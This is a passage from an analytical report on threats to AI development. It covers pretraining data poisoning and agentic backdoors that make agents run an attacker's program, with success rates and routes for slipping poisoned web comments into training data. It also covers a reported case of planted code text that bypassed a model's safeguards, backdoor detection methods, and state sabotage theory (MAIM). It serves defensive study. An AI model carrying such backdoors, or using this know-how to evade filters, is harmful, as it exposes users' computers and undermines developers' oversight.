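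Two experiments poisoned pretraining data and then continued through later training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, taught models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a much more dangerous behaviour in models trained as agents that type commands into a computer. A trigger made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing.

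| Experiment | Largest model | Poison in pretraining | Planted behaviour | Effect after later clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 420,000 tokens | Gibberish | Not tested |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 0.1% of tokens | Preference for one company | Shift fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, ordinary text as trigger | 4 billion | 100 million tokens | Running an attacker's program | Worked on 92.7% of prompts |
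| Hu and colleagues, rare string as trigger | 4 billion | About 500,000 tokens | Running an attacker's program | Worked on 1.4% of prompts |

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one attempt produced a harmful command. A result of 92.7% therefore implies an average success rate of at least 8% per attempt, which is still very high for a command that could give an attacker control of the user's computer.

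The last row is the fairest comparison with the 250-document experiment because the amount of poisoned text is similar. The backdoor barely survived, in a single training run. A comparable run with 200 times as much poisoned text reached 20%. A backdoor that triggers a harmful action therefore seems to need much more poisoned text than one that triggers gibberish, at least if it is to work reliably after later training.

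Model size had opposite effects in the two experiments. Later training removed more of the company preference from larger models, but the agents' backdoor was stronger in larger models. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning data contains many questions and opinions that can weaken a general preference, but almost never contains the trigger, so the model doesn't learn to ignore it. All the models were small, and neither trend will necessarily continue at commercial scale.

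Other recent research partly supports the fixed-number finding. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the absolute number of poisoned examples also determines whether agents that use software tools learn a backdoor. But in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a model's sensitivity to poison depended on its size and how far training had progressed. The figure of 250 is therefore better understood as the result for one simple backdoor than as a general threshold.

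### Getting the text into the training data

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into their training data. An outsider would have to get them past a developer's web crawlers and filters. Banerjee and Aarne liken this to "spray and pray". Anthropic likewise thinks access to the training data limits attackers more than the number of documents they need does.

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds that text planted in website comments would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of a large sample of web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages into plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters used for one open dataset. Multiplying these three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would succeed. They say an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to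 get 250 poisoned ones into the data.

Automated software could do that, but the estimate may be too low. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain only about 3% as much text as the documents in the earlier experiment. The researchers also did not post comments on real websites, where spam controls would block some attempts. Commercial developers have their own filters, which could be stricter or looser than the one tested.

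### Why Banerjee and Aarne put states first

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, ahead of company insiders and terrorist groups. States have money, skilled hackers and strong reasons to weaken a rival's technology. Banerjee and Aarne largely dismiss financially motivated criminals, who can make more from ransomware or stolen weights. They think the risk of exposure restrains states, because an attack on an American company could bring retaliation. That risk is probably smaller for a state that only posts text on public websites, since it doesn't have to break into anything.

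Banerjee and Aarne cite as precedents Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Triton, which attacked industrial control systems. Both are good evidence that states will secretly sabotage important technology, but neither involved training an AI model. The only real-world poisoning case they describe is the work of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. In 2025, Pliny reportedly placed text in public code repositories that later helped users bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. If the account is accurate, poisoning doesn't require a state's resources, which makes it harder to infer a state's involvement from the method alone.

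Banerjee argues elsewhere that the most successful sabotage may never become public, because victims prefer to keep quiet and attackers have no reason to boast. A lack of public cases therefore doesn't show that models are safe. But it also doesn't support the ranking, which is based on motive and ability, because outsiders would see no cases whether states were poisoning models successfully or had never tried.

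Banerjee and Aarne also concede that states are unlikely to spend much on degrading models now, because AI is not yet central to weapons development. They expect that to change, as do strategists who think states will sabotage rival AI projects to deter one another. A backdoor could be worth planting sooner if government agencies already use the model.

### Defences

Developers can start by recording where each piece of training data came from and every change they make to it. With these records, they can give less weight to pages that anyone can edit, or leave out readers' comments, as Graf and colleagues suggest. If a model later misbehaves, the same records may help investigators find the cause, but they cannot show that a reputable source was free of poison when the developer copied it.

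Filters can remove suspicious text before training, but Banerjee and Aarne are pessimistic about them. They calculate that even a filter that caught 99.9% of the poison would only raise the amount an attacker needs a thousandfold, which would still be a tiny share of a very large dataset. That increase matters, however, when it is hard to get text into the dataset. At the 0.13% success rate Graf and colleagues estimate, an attacker who needed 250,000 documents instead of 250 would have to try about 190 million pages, and a campaign that large would be difficult to hide. These figures assume that the filter can detect the poison, and Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which an AI judge failed to remove disguised examples even after the researchers had explained the attack to it.

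A company can require two people to approve any change to its training data, training code or filters, so that one recruited employee can't make it alone. It can also record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and check regularly that the model it serves still matches, which would reveal that someone had swapped the model. This check can't detect poisoning during training. The weights change at every step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with, and a model that learned from poisoned data will still match the fingerprint taken when training finished. Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of these controls slow researchers down, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

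Standard capability tests are little use for detecting backdoors. In the agent experiment, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on these tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Specialised tests work better. Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The result is promising, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. The scanner was also less reliable when the planted behaviour varied, and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

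A test can also help without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method produced similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the behaviour, but they would help an investigator narrow the search. Inspecting a model's internal state can mislead investigators, however. Researchers planted a harmless trigger in Gaperon-8B, an open model, to make it switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that simple language detectors still classified the model's internal state as English until late in its processing.

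Developers can also limit what a model can do, since no test is certain to find a backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating agents from sensitive systems and asking a person to confirm risky commands. The defences in *SilentCall* inspect an agent's requests to other software, because its visible answer can look the same whether or not the backdoor has been triggered. Such checks should work well against an agent that tries to run a program from an unknown source, but much less well against one that writes a subtle flaw into thousands of lines of code, which a human reviewer might approve.

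Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must commit to their poisoned text before defenders inspect the data and the model. This helps a developer who keeps good records and goes back to check, but it helps much less if nobody has a reason to suspect the model.

### Easy to deny, hard to use as a threat

A state could deny poisoning more easily than any of the attacks described so far, because investigators would first have to establish that an attack had happened. On the American scale, a successful operation could remain covert indefinitely. Even if investigators found the poisoned pages, they would learn more from the text about the intended behaviour than about who wrote it.

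Poisoning has the same weakness as other cyber weapons when used for coercion. Once the state demonstrated the backdoor, the developer could block the trigger or withdraw the model. But the developer would not know whether there were others, so the demonstration could frighten customers even after the company had dealt with the known one.

A state that planted poisoned data on the public web would have little control over whose models it affected, because developers in many countries, including its own, collect the same pages. A trigger that appears only in a particular government's software would limit the damage elsewhere. Using an insider would let the state choose the company more precisely, but would also give investigators a person to find.

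## The argument that states will sabotage each other's AI projects

None of the attacks described so far provides good evidence that a state chose its target to hold back a rival's AI, but according to one influential theory, states will soon have strong reasons to attack for that purpose. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a government that fears a rival's decisive lead in AI will disable the rival's project, and that because every government knows this, none will dare to rush ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that has discouraged nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

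The idea of attacking data centres to stop dangerous AI predates MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international ban on training the most advanced models, which participating states would enforce with airstrikes if necessary. MAIM needs no treaty, because states would act out of self-interest.

### The premises and the steps of escalation

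The first premise is that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate all others. It could invent weapons faster than rivals could respond and might even disable their nuclear forces. The most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds a better one. A lead of a few months could then become enormous. The leading state might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its rivals.

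The second premise is that rivals will see the danger and won't rely on promises. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

The third premise is that rivals can sabotage an AI project. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax and that the supply of the best chips is fragile. A company could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it needs for the race.

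A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI projects and then secretly sabotage training runs. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They think states will be tempted to attack anyway, and they want to make that less dangerous. They recommend that states tell each other which projects they would consider threatening, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections. They also recommend that states avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing a bid for dominance.

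This last recommendation conflicts with most advice on securing AI infrastructure. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose SL5, the highest level of cybersecurity. A company below SL5 could still keep out criminals, but the most capable states could steal its model weights as well as sabotage its work. A commenter defending the paper under a critical article accepts this and calls weight theft "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between rivals.

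### Whether a rival can see the danger

Progress in AI research is much harder to detect from abroad than a missile launch, which radar can pick up. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that spies may concentrate on chips, computing power and data centres and miss a breakthrough in algorithms or model design. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, which it had reportedly built with much less money and hardware than comparable American models. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack.

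Even a government that knows about all of a rival's AI projects may misjudge what they could lead to. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could know about every large American cluster and still not feel threatened.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. But their proposal relies on visibility more than most alternatives do. They want to improve it through inspections, which they expect rivals to accept under the threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see. The objection is a little too strong, since ordinary spying could reveal enough to make a threat partly credible. The same spying could also help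 a state steal its rival's methods, so the rival would have good reason to resist it.

### How much time sabotage would buy

If a saboteur corrupts a training run, the developer may lose only the work done since the last good checkpoint. Destroying hardware does more lasting damage, but MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed development but never stopped it. The results of such exercises depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage, so they are weak evidence about real data centres.

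Missile strikes might not be much more effective. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But an attacker might not need to hit that many, because a small number of very large sites hold much of the computing power used for training.

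Delaney counts MAIM attacks as effective if they delay American AI by at least six months. Replacing the Yandex equipment damaged in Ukraine's strikes could take up to six months, according to one estimate. But an American company with more sites and legal access to chips would probably recover faster.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage can work without stopping a project completely, because a state that expects attacks has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. Delaney adds that a rival could plant a backdoor in an American model, or just claim to have done so, and the US government might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes.

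### Red lines and retaliation

Hendrycks's clearest example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that by then it may be too late. Some researchers think the resulting cycle of AI systems improving AI could finish too quickly for a rival to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years in most projections. A developer could also approach the line gradually, automating a little more of its research each month, so that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

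Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American grid. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout and regard it as an attack, whereas automating research is gradual and looks like normal business.

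MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to monitor, but states would have to give up a lot of useful AI to stay behind the line.

The victim might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A threat that China would be afraid to carry out might not deter anyone. In RAND's first response to the theory, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that constant suspicion could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

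Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, so each side has to know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because the risk of losing a project can deter a developer even if it doesn't know who the saboteur is. If so, deniable sabotage would still work as a deterrent, unless the victim blames the failures on faulty equipment and repairs it.

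Delaney assigns rough probabilities to the steps of the argument, assuming that the United States leads and China is the one to attack. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack and cause a delay of at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this happens. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States doesn't back down, which is the outcome the critics fear most. These estimates are one researcher's judgements. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces the 25% to 15%, and raising each by ten increases it to 39%.

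### When sabotage would pay

An invented example shows how these disagreements affect the decision to attack. A country suspects that its rival is close to a decisive lead. Losing the race would cost it 100 points, and it needs 12 months to catch up. If the rival really is close, each month of delay avoids a twelfth of the loss. If the rival isn't close, delaying it achieves nothing, but the risk of retaliation is the same. Sabotage is then better than doing nothing when

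p × (m ÷ 12) × 100 > R,

where p is the probability that the rival is close, m is the delay in months and R is the expected cost of retaliation.

| Method | Delay | Expected cost of retaliation | Better than nothing if p is above | Best option if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyber sabotage | 1 month | 2 | 24% | 24% to 48% |
| Open cyberattack | 3 months | 10 | 40% | 48% to 80% |
| Missile strikes | 9 months | 50 | 67% | Above 80% |

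With these figures, the country should use harsher methods as it becomes more certain, much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. But it may overestimate how certain it is. Suppose it starts with p at 10%, and its spies correctly raise the alarm in 80% of cases where the rival is close but also raise a false alarm in 20% of cases where it isn't. After an alarm, the probability that the rival is close is

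0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 31%,

which justifies only covert sabotage. A leader who hears that the spies are "80% accurate" and takes this to mean an 80% chance of danger would be on the verge of ordering missile strikes.

Better intelligence would prevent that mistake, but not always an attack. At p = 50%, the country's best option is an open cyberattack. If inspections revealed the truth, the country would do nothing half the time and launch missiles the other half. MAIM's defenders would reply that the rival, knowing this, would stay away from the threshold.

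The expected harm from losing has an even larger effect. If leaders rate that harm at 1,000 points instead of 100, and nothing else changes, missile strikes become the best option whenever p is above 8%, so they would launch them at the original 10%, before any alarm. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will give one country complete dominance. A leader who agreed with him would rate the harm from losing much lower, and might do nothing on the same evidence that would lead a more frightened leader to start a war.

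Deterrence also depends on what the rival gains by stopping. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that halts its own project loses much the same thing as one whose project an enemy destroys. In the example, a nine-month delay leaves the rival with a 25% chance of winning the race. If winning is worth 100 points, continuing is worth 25 on average before counting any other damage from the attack, while stopping with nothing in return is worth zero. The rival should therefore continue unless that other damage would exceed 25 points.

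An agreement to slow down together could persuade the rival to stop. If the agreement were worth 40 points to the rival, stopping would be better than facing missiles. But if the rival expected only covert sabotage, it would still have a 92% chance of winning and should continue, as the players in MIRI's exercises did.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes too far in calling MAIM "demonstrably false" on the grounds that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. If both countries value the agreement at 40 points and each is sure that the other would detect a breach and respond with missiles, neither gains by racing. But they would have to be sure of this while each has strong reasons to hide what it is doing.

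### Whether better protection makes war less likely

Two RAND proposals from 2026 reject MAIM's advice against heavy protection. Under Mazarr's proposal, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would hide, disperse and harden their own systems in case the promises fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make AI systems more resilient, and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down.

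The invented example supports them on one point, that dispersal can discourage strikes. If dispersal cut the delay caused by missile strikes from nine months to three, the strikes would save the attacker at most 25 points and lose it 50, so they would never be worthwhile, whatever the attacker knew. A data centre owner who keeps a second cluster and spare transformers would therefore make an attack less attractive as well as easier to recover from.

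Protecting only against hackers could have the opposite effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. In the example, a country at p = 70% would choose an open cyberattack, but if no cyberattack could work, its next best option would be missiles. *Against racing to AGI* opposes racing altogether, but its warning is still a reason to improve physical protection and dispersal along with cybersecurity. It isn't a good reason to leave model weights exposed to theft.

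The AI and security experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority. Such a strategy would use deterrence to protect AI projects, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of attacking them.

### Resources that a rival can attack

The MAIM paper mostly covers attacks on data centres and the work done in them. A model by Clancy and Naugle, of the University of Maryland and the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, covers more of what an AI industry needs. Each country in the model builds up its own supply of chips, electricity, water, training data and skilled staff, and degrades its rival's.

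The model is a diagram of causes and effects. As a country's AI industry grows, it runs short of some resource and invests in more of it. New capacity takes time to arrive, longer for some resources than for others. If the shortage lasts too long, growth stops. An attacker would therefore do best to find out which resource is scarcest. Suppose a country has enough chips for 100 units of computing but enough electricity for only 60. Destroying a fifth of its chips would not reduce its computing, because the remaining chips could still use all the available electricity. Cutting its electricity by a fifth would reduce its computing from 60 units to 48.

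Many communities already oppose new data centres and the power and water projects that serve them. Clancy and Naugle also suggest that a foreign government could secretly encourage this opposition, a method that would suit a hybrid campaign. A delayed building permit might slow an AI company as much as a fire, with little risk of retaliation. Foreign involvement would also be very hard to distinguish from ordinary local politics, and people who simply dislike the noise could be accused of working for a foreign state.

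The model doesn't yet have equations or fitted data, so it can't predict how many months an attack would delay a project. It also leaves out data poisoning, tampering with chip supplies and improvements in efficiency. Omitting efficiency is a serious gap because the model measures a country's AI power largely by its total computing capacity. If a company learned to train an equally good AI system with half the chips and then bought fewer chips, it would look weaker in the model. Clancy and Naugle acknowledge most of these omissions and plan to build a numerical simulation.

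### What the strikes of 2026 show

No government that claimed responsibility for strikes on data centres in 2026 is reported to have justified them as a way of stopping superintelligence. Iran and Russia said their targets had military uses, and Ukraine said it was retaliating. Even if Ukraine also wanted to damage Russian AI, Yandex was not about to gain a decisive lead over the rest of the world.

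The strikes do support the claim that large data centres are physically vulnerable. They also weaken one objection to the theory. Before the strikes, Wildeford and Delaney wrote that governments considered missile attacks on data centres unacceptable, but saw training AI as normal and legitimate. Three governments have since attacked data centres and publicly said so.

But all three were already at war, so the strikes are weak evidence of whether China would bomb a data centre in Texas during peacetime, when doing so could start a war between nuclear powers. Delaney thinks such attacks would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. Even then, China might attack American data centres to weaken the war effort, whether or not it feared superintelligence.

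MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen states use threats or sabotage to stop a rival's AI. Some covert sabotage may have gone unnoticed. Mazarr's simpler explanation is that American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a long competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, neither government yet accepts the theory's first premise.

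## What threat assessments claim and what they rest on

Governments and researchers publish assessments of the danger to AI companies, though it is hard for outsiders to tell how seriously governments take the case for sabotaging a rival's AI. Some of these assessments summarise secret intelligence that readers can't check. Others rely on recorded incidents, interviews with experts or surveys of data-centre staff. Several rest mostly on the argument that AI is so valuable that somebody must want to attack it.

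### Secret intelligence, summarised in public

The U.S. intelligence agencies based their joint 2026 Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) on information available up to 14 March, about two weeks after Iranian drones first hit Amazon's data centres. In the section on AI, the agencies call China the most capable competitor and say it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. They do not claim in that section that anyone has stolen model weights, broken into an AI laboratory or attacked a data centre.

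The agencies' broader warnings cover AI companies without naming them. The agencies call China the "most active and persistent cyber threat" to American government, private-sector and critical infrastructure networks, and say that China and Russia are both continuing to pre-position access for possible later attacks. They also judge that hostile hackers will "almost certainly" keep up their attacks, which in American intelligence reports means a probability of at least 95%, but continued attacks were easy to predict. The agencies give no confidence level for a more interesting claim, that many countries are now more willing to use deniable or violent methods short of war.

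The passage on North Korea may matter most to a laboratory. North Korean IT workers get jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and the agencies think the country's growing use of insiders threatens even well-defended targets. A laboratory with a well-defended network could still hire one of these workers as a remote engineer without anyone having met them. The passage doesn't mention any laboratory that has done so.

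The public assessment is probably a poor guide to what the agencies know. It concentrates on threats over the next year, and the agencies tell policymakers more in classified settings. The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's analysis of cyber threats but criticized it for hedging on specific operations under way. American agencies have since been more specific about distillation. In September, three of them said it was "likely" happening with Beijing's awareness.

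The European warnings of 2026 are mostly about Russian sabotage. In September Denmark warned that Russia was actively preparing attacks, and Britain's alert in November concerned firms that help Ukraine's armed forces. If these warnings rest on intelligence about real plans, as the Danish wording implies, they are better evidence than most think-tank forecasts. But they give an AI company little to act on unless it works for Ukraine.

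### Incidents at other kinds of target

The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, produced *Securing the Stack* (2026) with graduate researchers at Columbia University. The report makes a much broader claim, calling the data centres that run AI for government and infrastructure "increasingly lucrative targets for espionage, cyberattacks, sabotage, and kinetic warfare". It does not state a level of confidence.

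Most of the incidents in the report hit something other than AI infrastructure. In November 2023 Iranian hackers broke into equipment at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced it to operate by hand. In 2024 hackers associated with Ukraine's security service claimed to have destroyed a data centre that served Russian military, energy and telecoms operators. The report also covers Volt Typhoon's access to American utilities. These cases show that states can reach the kinds of water, power and computer systems that AI depends on. Only Iran's strikes on Amazon hit American-owned data centres, and the evidence doesn't establish that Iran chose them because of AI.

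The American Security Project's report also changes the meaning of one of its best sources. CISA and its partners had high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt physical services, and separately saw signs that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The report applies the high confidence to the five years of access and calls disruption China's "explicit aim", although China publicly denies the whole campaign. The footnote cites a congressional briefing and a letter from members of Congress instead of CISA's advisory, which may explain the confusion.

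The report says that rival countries are the most likely and most capable of the actors who have gained unauthorised physical access to data centres. It attributes this to security firms, citing a magazine article about the growing business of guarding data centres. The firms may well be right, but they have a commercial interest in the claim. The report itself considers Americans more likely than foreign states to physically attack a data centre in the United States. Both claims can be true if foreign states break in mostly to spy.

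The American Security Project acknowledges that such intrusions are rarely reported, because no general rule requires operators to report them. Operators do have some disclosure duties, and Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* notes that more than 50 state breach-notification laws, or federal rules such as the Securities and Exchange Commission's, may apply. But the state laws mainly protect personal data, so photographing a cooling plant or copying model weights might not trigger them.

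### Where the 61% comes from

The American Security Project reports that 61% of surveyed professionals "cite physical security as a leading threat to U.S. data centers", up from 40% in 2024 and ahead of ransomware. The figure comes from AFCOM, an association for people who work in data centres. Kleyman (2026) describes the same result in *The New Front Line* as 61% of respondents ranking "human threats, internal or external" among their top concerns, compared with 58% for ransomware.

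An employee who sells a password is an internal human threat, even if they never touch a server. The American Security Project's reading is understandable, since Kleyman also uses the figure to argue for better physical security, but the question covered more than physical threats. Nothing in AFCOM's public description limits the figure to American data centres either.

Earlier results are available in AFCOM's *Ninth Annual State of the Data Center Industry Report*, which asked respondents for their top five concerns.

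| Edition | Human threats | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40% | 54% |
| 2025 | 57% | 60% |
| 2026 | 61% | 58% |

Most of the rise since 2024 had therefore happened by the 2025 edition. The survey for the 2026 edition also predates the war in the Gulf, so its respondents can't have been reacting to Iran's drones. *Beyond the AI Hype* (Kleyman, 2025) invited readers to take part in the survey by 14 November 2025.

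An open invitation attracts people who happen to see it and have time to respond, so the respondents may not resemble the industry as a whole. The number of respondents is also unclear. AFCOM's website describes the *State of the Data Center 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) only as drawing on "a survey of data center professionals", and the full report is for members.

The number of respondents matters because human threats and ransomware are only three percentage points apart, which would be 12 people in a survey of 400. Even in a random sample, it would take about 2,000 respondents to be reasonably sure that the gap was not chance, assuming that naming one concern made people no more or less likely to name the other. The earlier jump from 40% to 57% is far more likely to be real, since random samples of about 65 people in each year would be enough to establish it.

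By contrast, Uptime Institute's *Data Center Security Survey 2025* includes its dates (June to August 2025) and sample size (over 980). Its questions also cover things respondents can observe at work. It found that fewer than half of the operators have a dedicated cybersecurity team, which is more useful to a data-centre owner trying to identify likely weaknesses than a ranking of fears. Neither survey can show whether a state is planning an attack.

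### What experts told interviewers

Some of the most specific claims about attacks on AI data centres come from a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. According to TIME's article on the report, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who wrote it, spoke to national security officials and data-centre operators. They heard of one attack in which someone stole intellectual property from an AI data centre of a leading American technology company, and of a failed attack on a component whose loss could have shut down a similar site for months. They estimated that an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year.

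The theft is an important case if the published account is accurate, but the account names neither the company nor the attacker, and the stolen "intellectual property" could be anything from a chip layout to a model's weights. Technical details of the cheap attack were withheld, which is sensible but prevents other engineers from checking the estimate.

*AI Security Priorities* used interviews more systematically, to decide how to respond to the danger. Its researchers interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society, then held a workshop. More than 20 people took part in all, and they scored possible projects for importance and cost-effectiveness.

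Better sharing of information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance, behind the national deterrence strategy. The top two projects for cost-effectiveness were much more modest. The first was a public collection of security tools and guidance, and the second was a set of specifications for red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Information sharing ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, so it did well on both measures.

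The high ranking of deterrence reflects a view that no single company can withstand everything a state could bring against it. A company can't deter a state on its own, because only a government can credibly threaten sanctions or retaliation. But the participants were ranking remedies, so their scores are good evidence of what well-informed people want done and much weaker evidence of how often states attack AI companies. There were also so few participants that inviting a couple of different people could have changed the order.

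### Reasoning from value and motive

Al Neyadi (2026), in *Digital Deterrence Architecture for the Protection of AI Data Centers*, concludes that AI data centres are attractive to criminals and states because they concentrate valuable models, data and computing power. He reaches this conclusion without drawing on any actual incidents, using a review of earlier research, a comparison of British, European and American policy, a classification of threats and a set of imagined attacks.

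That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is, and it can miss threats. His four main threats are model theft, poisoned data, digital disruption of power and cooling, and compromised supplies. The four do not include drone attacks, although the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS published his paper on its website seven weeks after drones hit two data centres in the UAE.

Banerjee and Aarne reason similarly when they suggest that North Korea would be "heavily incentivized" to put a backdoor in AI agents if it learned that the US government was using them. That may be true, but North Korea has many targets with a more immediate payoff. The US agencies estimate that it nets at least $1 billion a year from cryptocurrency theft and other financial crime.

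### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* gave the field a common way to describe how much protection a laboratory needs. It lists 38 routes by which an attacker could obtain weights, including running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, entering the building, tampering with supplies, and bribing or threatening employees. It then estimates which routes would be open to each of five classes of attacker and defines a security level to match each class.

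| Level | Operation it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic hacking | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
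| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence service can appear at more than one level. It might spend $10,000 trying a known flaw on hundreds of companies and $1 billion on a single company it badly wants to enter. The largest dollar increase in the attacker's budget is between SL4 and SL5, from $10 million to $1 billion. Whether a laboratory needs SL5 depends on how much a leading state wants its weights, and there is very little public evidence about that.

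The scale is less useful for other kinds of attack. The two teenagers who burned satellite antennas in Bulgaria had the people and time of an SL1 operation, but good network security would not have stopped them. A company could protect its weights well and still have only an ordinary fence around its outdoor electrical transformers.

### What the highest level would require

RAND's report describes SL5 mainly by the attacker it should withstand. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a draft attempt to turn that description into specifications a company could build to. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. The aim is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a laboratory switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft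 therefore starts with what takes longest, such as buildings and chips.

The standard is written for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a laboratory to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. They argue that states would have strong incentives to steal such a model or to stop a rival from having one. This is again reasoning from motive, but they use it to choose what to design against, and a plausible worst case is a sensible basis for that choice.

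The laboratory would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the internet. Separate areas of that network, called weight enclaves, would hold the protected models, each enclave confined to one facility. Staff would have to test and digitally sign every program before it could run there. The buildings would follow an adapted version of the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding to block the faint radio signals that computers give off.

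A physical limit on the speed of data leaving an enclave is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over an ordinary fast link of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in

16 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 1,600 seconds,

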